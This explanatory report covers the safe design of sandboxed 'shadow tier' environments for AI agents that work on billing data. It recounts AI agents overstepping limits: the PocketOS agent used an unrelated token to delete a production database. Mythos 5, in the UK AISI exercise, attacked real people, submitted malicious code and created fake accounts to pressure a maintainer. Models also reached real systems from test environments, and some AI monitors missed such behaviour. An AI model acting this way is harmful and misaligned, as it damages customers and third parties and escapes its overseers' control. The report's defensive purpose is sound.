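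Tools are harder to simulate because their results depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had one model imitate tool results for a coding agent and asked another to pick the real record from each pair. At first the second model mistook the simulated record for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. The share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the code from the right date, the original record, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) also reports a simulated coding job that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. A convincing copy is possible, but OpenAI's relied on real records and live services that full separation would forbid.

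### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose the billing agent completes 20 sessions on masked branches without deleting a genuine invoice. Even if the branches matched production perfectly and the sessions were independent, the agent could still fail in almost 14% of sessions, because an agent with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of 20 clean sessions in a row:

(1 − 0.139)²⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 300 clean sessions, the same calculation puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1%, but that limit accounts only for chance. The real rate could be higher, however many sessions the company runs, if the branches contain no genuine same-day purchases or if the agent is more careful when it suspects a test.

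Differences between the copy and production can also cause failures. An agent may delete the wrong invoice because masking hid the detail that distinguished it, or take a risk because it believes the branch is disposable. An engineer can restore the detail or remove the signs that the session is a test, then repeat the session from the same snapshot. If the agent makes the same mistake, the copy is less likely to be the cause.

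A company can also measure how well its branches predict production. Before promoting a batch of deletions, it could use the branch sessions to estimate the error rate and record that estimate. Clerks could then check a random sample of the promoted deletions against the original records. If the company expected one error per 1,000 deletions and the clerks find ten, it should find out what the copy lacks before it lets the agent handle another batch.

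## What happens when the agent reaches services outside the copy

A company that copies its billing database can't also copy the payment provider, the email service or the cloud platform that hosts the database. These adjacent services are outside the copied data, but the agent or the copied software can still reach them. An agent can do lasting damage through them even if every database write goes to a branch.

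### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It ran its systems on the cloud platform Railway, and its developers used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account of the deletion comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

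1. During a routine task in staging, the agent met a credential mismatch, which means that a password or key wasn't the one the system expected.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that can hold a database's files.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
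4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the platform commands. Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, and its backups disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Like the Replit agent's explanation, this is poor evidence of the cause, and neither Crane nor Railway explained how the agent came to name the production volume. The agent also quoted its rule against destructive commands, but the rule was about git, a program that tracks changes to code, and didn't mention cloud storage. People can only write rules against dangers they have thought of. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

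The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### When it happened and what Railway recovered

Accounts disagree about the date of the incident. In a post on Saturday 25 April, Crane wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* gives the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Sunday was the day after the post.

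The accounts also disagree about the damage. When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't say whether it could recover anything newer. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, accordingly lists significant data loss. But according to Leib, Crane had already announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later confirmed that this took 30 minutes once the two were in contact. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also describes a full recovery. PocketOS and its customers therefore lost access to the data for a weekend, not permanently.

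It is less clear what backups Railway keeps. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. But in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a support thread about data from before 12 March 2026, a Railway employee told another customer that the company kept no automatic backups of volumes beyond a 48-hour grace period. These statements could both be true if Railway kept the disaster backups only for its own emergencies. Even so, customers can't count on these backups in their recovery plans when Railway's staff say they don't exist.

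### Why a separate staging environment did not help

Lemkin's app on Replit used the same database for development and production. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the token in the unrelated file also gave authority over production. Keeping staging and production data separate doesn't protect either from an agent that can manage both.

Railway offered several kinds of token. An account token works on everything in the customer's account, a workspace token on one workspace, and a project token on one project or one environment within it. A user can also grant specific permissions to an outside app. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, while Abdelwahab wrote that the right scope existed but Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

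Railway and Crane are partly talking about different limits. Railway's first three levels restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict what a token can do, so that one for web domains can't delete storage. Abdelwahab doesn't describe such a limit for ordinary tokens. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database, though it might still have let the agent delete the staging volume, which would have been a nuisance.

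Railway has since changed its API so that every deletion waits 48 hours and the customer can undo it. Its dashboard already worked this way, but the older route that the agent used did not. This is a good fix because it works no matter who sends the request or why. Railway also promoted a feature called Guardrails, but its two policies at the time restricted public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have stopped the deletion. Railway's new connection for AI tools offers only predefined tools, but an agent can still misuse those tools, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't go rogue through it is too strong.

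A shadow tier has the same weakness if the company manages the masked branch and production through one account. A stray management token might let the agent delete production without connecting to the database. It might also let the agent create a branch from production that contains customers' real names.

### Five routes out of a database branch

| Route | Why the branch doesn't cover it | Main control |
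|---|---|---|
| Management interfaces | The request goes to the platform that hosts the database, not to the database | Separate accounts; narrow, short-lived tokens |
| Messages and payments | The copied software calls other companies' services | Stubs; providers' test modes |
| Queues, caches and search indexes | The copy and production may share them | Separate instances |
| The open internet | The agent can send data or requests anywhere | Refuse outbound traffic by default |
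| Backups | An account that can delete the database may also be able to delete its backups | Storage under another authority |

None of these controls replaces the others. A company could remove every stray credential and still send customers false receipts through a job that already has its own key.

### Stray credentials and management interfaces

The strongest arrangement keeps production and the shadow tier in separate cloud accounts, with no credential that works in both. If the billing agent then finds a forgotten token in a settings file, the worst it can do is destroy copies.

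Within the shadow tier's account, each token should grant only the permissions the task needs. The agent needs to query and change one branch, so its token shouldn't be able to create branches, delete volumes or issue further tokens. If tokens also expire after an hour, one that a developer left in a file last month no longer works. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so expiry offers little protection when the agent finds a valid token.

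Before a session starts, the company can search the environment's files for anything that looks like a password or key. This is worth doing, but it misses credentials that aren't in files. On many cloud platforms, an agent that can run commands on a machine can get a temporary credential belonging to that machine from a special local address. The company should therefore give the machine almost no permissions, or block the address.

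The company can also keep credentials away from the agent by having a proxy add them to the requests it approves, much as in tianpan.co's design for isolated agents. The agent can then use a service without holding a key that it could try elsewhere.

Crane wants the most destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the request by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't work, because an agent that can name a volume in a request can also type it into a confirmation. An approval on an employee's phone is much better, provided the agent can't read the employee's messages.

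### The receipt email

Even when credentials are under control, copied software can still act on its own. When the billing agent deletes invoice 1042 on its branch, the copied receipt job may use a live key from the copied settings to email the customer. The agent didn't try to send an email. A check of its tool calls would show one permitted deletion, and a check of the database would show that production hadn't changed.

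Even if the customer table on the branch contains only invented addresses, the agent can still email a real person, because an invented address can belong to somebody. If the masking software makes up "lena.fox" at a popular email provider, a real Lena Fox may receive a receipt for a stranger's invoice. The company should use domains reserved for examples, such as example.com, where no customer has a mailbox.

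Real addresses may also remain in the table where many programs store outgoing messages until a background job sends them. Suppose the company takes its snapshot while 300 receipts are waiting. Production sends them as usual. When the copied software starts, its own job finds the same 300 receipts on the branch and sends them again, to the real addresses if nobody masked that table. This can happen before the agent has done anything. The company should therefore empty such tables, or at least keep the jobs switched off until it has replaced the live keys.

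Payments carry the same risk, with more serious consequences. The billing software may charge saved cards on the first of each month. It usually stores a reference to each card rather than the card number, and the payment provider accepts that reference with the company's live key. If the shadow tier has copies of the references and the key and is still running on the first, it could charge every customer a second time.

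Stubs, such as the mocks and fakes used under full separation, record the software's requests without passing them on. A payment provider's test mode runs on the provider's own systems, which check each request and return the usual errors, but no money moves. Test mode therefore shows more reliably whether the provider would accept a refund. Its main inconvenience is that cards saved in live mode usually don't exist there, so the company has to give its copied customers test cards before the agent can refund anyone. The shadow tier also needs an outbound connection to the provider, whereas a stub can run inside the tier.

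Switching off the receipt job would be simpler than either, but the company wouldn't see what emails the agent's changes would trigger. If the job runs against a stub and the agent deletes 200 duplicate invoices, the stub records 200 emails. The company then knows that promoting the deletions to production will email 200 people about invoices they may never have noticed, and it can pause the job there or write a better message first.

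Whichever substitute the company chooses, a mistake should cause an error rather than send a real email. If the shadow tier contains no live key and its network blocks the real email service, a developer who forgets to redirect one program will see a failed connection.

### Shared queues, caches and search indexes

Large systems rarely keep everything in one database. They also use queues to pass work between programs, caches to keep common results quickly available, and separate indexes for searching. If an engineer branches the database but leaves the other settings unchanged, the copy connects to production's queues, caches, and search indexes.

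A queue is a list of jobs that one program adds to and another works through. If the copied billing software shares a queue with production, each can process jobs meant for the other. The copied software might add a job reporting the deletion of invoice 1042, and a production program might then remove the real invoice's PDF. Or suppose a customer pays £80 and the payment provider's notice enters the shared queue. If the copied software picks it up first, it marks the invoice as paid on the branch and removes the notice from the queue. After the company discards the branch, production still shows the customer as owing £80.

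A cache stores recent results under labels so that software doesn't have to fetch them again. The company left the invoice numbers unmasked, so the branch and production would both use a label such as "invoice 1041". When the agent opens that invoice through the copied software, the shared cache may return production's version, with Anna Reid's real name. If the copy stores its version first, Anna Reid may open her own invoice and find it addressed to Lena Fox. Together, these failures would break both rules of the shadow tier, even though the branch and its masking worked correctly.

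If the sandbox shares a search index with production, the agent's deletion of invoice 1042 could remove the invoice from production's search results. The row would still be in the live database, but clerks searching for it would find nothing. The index might also contain the unmasked text of every comment.

Some companies separate these services by prefix, labeling everything in the copy "shadow-". This works as long as every program adds the prefix, but an old script that leaves it out will access production's data. Separate instances with separate credentials are safer because the old script would fail to connect. The company also has to build the copy's search index from the masked branch, because an index copied from production would contain the real names.

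### The open internet

An agent may need the internet to download a software package or read a provider's documentation. The safest rule is to block outbound traffic except to approved destinations. Otherwise, a billing agent that has trouble reading a PDF invoice might upload it to a free conversion website, even without bad intent or an attacker.

A test in July 2026 showed how much further an agent might go. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems but deliberately left internet access on, partly so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses of the models.

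UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

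The agents used a connection that the institute had given them for another purpose, and none broke out of its sandbox. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had to go beyond the exercise to solve it, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute hadn't told them not to use the internet in this way, because it thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions.

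Better instructions might not have prevented this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without a valid basis, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall.

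The choice of model mattered more. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The figures suggest that a company shouldn't leave a connection open on the assumption that its agent will use it only as intended, though they don't predict how often a billing agent would attack anybody.

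The institute's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but by then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days. Monitoring the agent's reasoning might have been quicker, but it could also have failed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic acknowledged one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified, though the company said its internal systems would have flagged it immediately. Monitoring network traffic is therefore useful in a shadow tier too, because it doesn't depend on how the agent justifies its actions.

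The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its work, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring of tests. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

### When nobody knows the connection exists

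In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests, because a configuration error had given the models internet access. The models had been told that the production systems were a test environment. The people running the tests believed this too, whereas UK AISI had known that its agents were online.

Anthropic found these cases only when it reviewed its past tests, after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Those models had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a later and larger search, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic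 found the same incidents, which by then numbered four, and no others of similar severity. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

Before each session, a company can run a much easier check, in which a short program inside the shadow tier tries to reach an ordinary website, the production database, the live email service and the cloud platform's management interface. If any attempt succeeds, the session shouldn't start. The program has to run on the agent's machine with the agent's credentials, because a network diagram shows only the intended design, which may differ from the actual network. This check wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's escape, in which the models opened a new route during the test, so the company also needs to watch outbound traffic while the agent works.

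### Backups under another authority

Backups are the last protection, so whoever can delete production shouldn't also be able to delete the backups. The company can keep them in a separate account or with another provider, and let production systems add new backups but not remove old ones. Neither the agent nor any program in the shadow tier should have a credential for the backup account.

An agent that can read and restore backups can also get around the masking, because a backup of the billing database contains every customer's real details.

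Railway's 48-hour delay gives some of the same protection, because the company can cancel a deletion that it notices in time. But a deletion on Friday evening might go unnoticed until Monday, after the 48 hours have passed. Companies should also practise restoring their backups, because a dashboard can be misleading. PocketOS's backups appeared to be gone when they weren't, and a backup that looks healthy may be incomplete.

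### How a rollback can repeat a payment

Restoring a database doesn't restore the services around it. When PocketOS went back to its three-month-old backup, some newer customers no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Before Railway recovered the newer data, Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks.

An agent can make this worse because it carries on working after the rollback. Suppose customer 7 paid both invoice 1041 and its duplicate, 1042, and the agent has a live connection to the payment provider. It owes the customer one refund of £120:

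| Step | Refunds in the agent's memory and database | Refunds the provider has paid |
|---|---|---|
| The company saves a checkpoint | None | None |
| The agent refunds invoice 1042 | £120 | £120 |
| The agent makes an unrelated mistake, and the company restores the checkpoint | None | £120 |
| The agent resumes the task | £120 | £240 |

The rollback erased the agent's record of the first refund. The more completely the environment restores the session, the less evidence remains that the money has gone. A rapid rollback system such as DeltaBox wouldn't help, because it can't undo changes on another company's servers.

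A rollback can also erase the database's record that an approval was used. If an employee approved one refund, the agent could then make a second payment with what appears to be valid permission.

The usual protection against duplicate payments is an idempotency key, a code the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. The payment provider stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the first result and doesn't pay again. Programmers use these keys mainly for lost replies. If a connection fails just after a program requests a refund, the program can't tell whether the refund went through, so it resends the request with the same key.

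An ordinary program repeats its request exactly. A language model that resumes from a checkpoint writes a new one, and it may choose different wording or a different key. The protection therefore depends on where the key comes from:

| Source of the key | What happens after the rollback |
|---|---|
| The agent makes up a new key for each request | The provider treats the request as new and pays again |
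| Software calculates the key from the full text of the request | The provider recognises the repeat only if the agent uses exactly the same words |
| Software generates a random key and saves it in the restored database | The saved key disappears, so the software generates another and the provider pays again |
| Software builds the key from the purpose, such as "refund of invoice 1042" | The provider recognises the repeat and returns the first result |

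The last method is the best of these, but the key has to identify the particular refund, for example by the payment it reverses. Otherwise, if the company owes a customer two separate refunds of £60 on the same invoice, the provider will treat the second as a repeat of the first. Providers also don't have to keep keys for ever, so a company can't rely on the keys when it restores a session from several weeks ago.

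Holding the payment back, as Cordon does with emails, avoids the problem while the task runs. Atomix holds back only some actions, so a company that labels refunds as reversible still needs keys for them.

Planarian keeps the messages from an abandoned attempt, so the restored agent could still read that it had refunded invoice 1042. This helps only if the agent notices the message and draws the right conclusion. Planarian can restore database rows, but it can't undo an email that a customer has already read. To reverse a refund, the company would have to charge the customer again, possibly without permission.

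A company that lets an agent use live services should therefore log every outside action somewhere a rollback can't change. The software around the agent, not the agent, should write an entry before it sends each request and add the result afterwards. After a rollback, it can compare the log with the restored database, ask the payment provider about any request without a recorded result, and add the missing refunds to the database before the agent resumes. The log is even more important for email, because an email service may not recognise repeated requests. The receipt job can check the log before sending a message about invoice 1042 and skip it if the customer has already received one.
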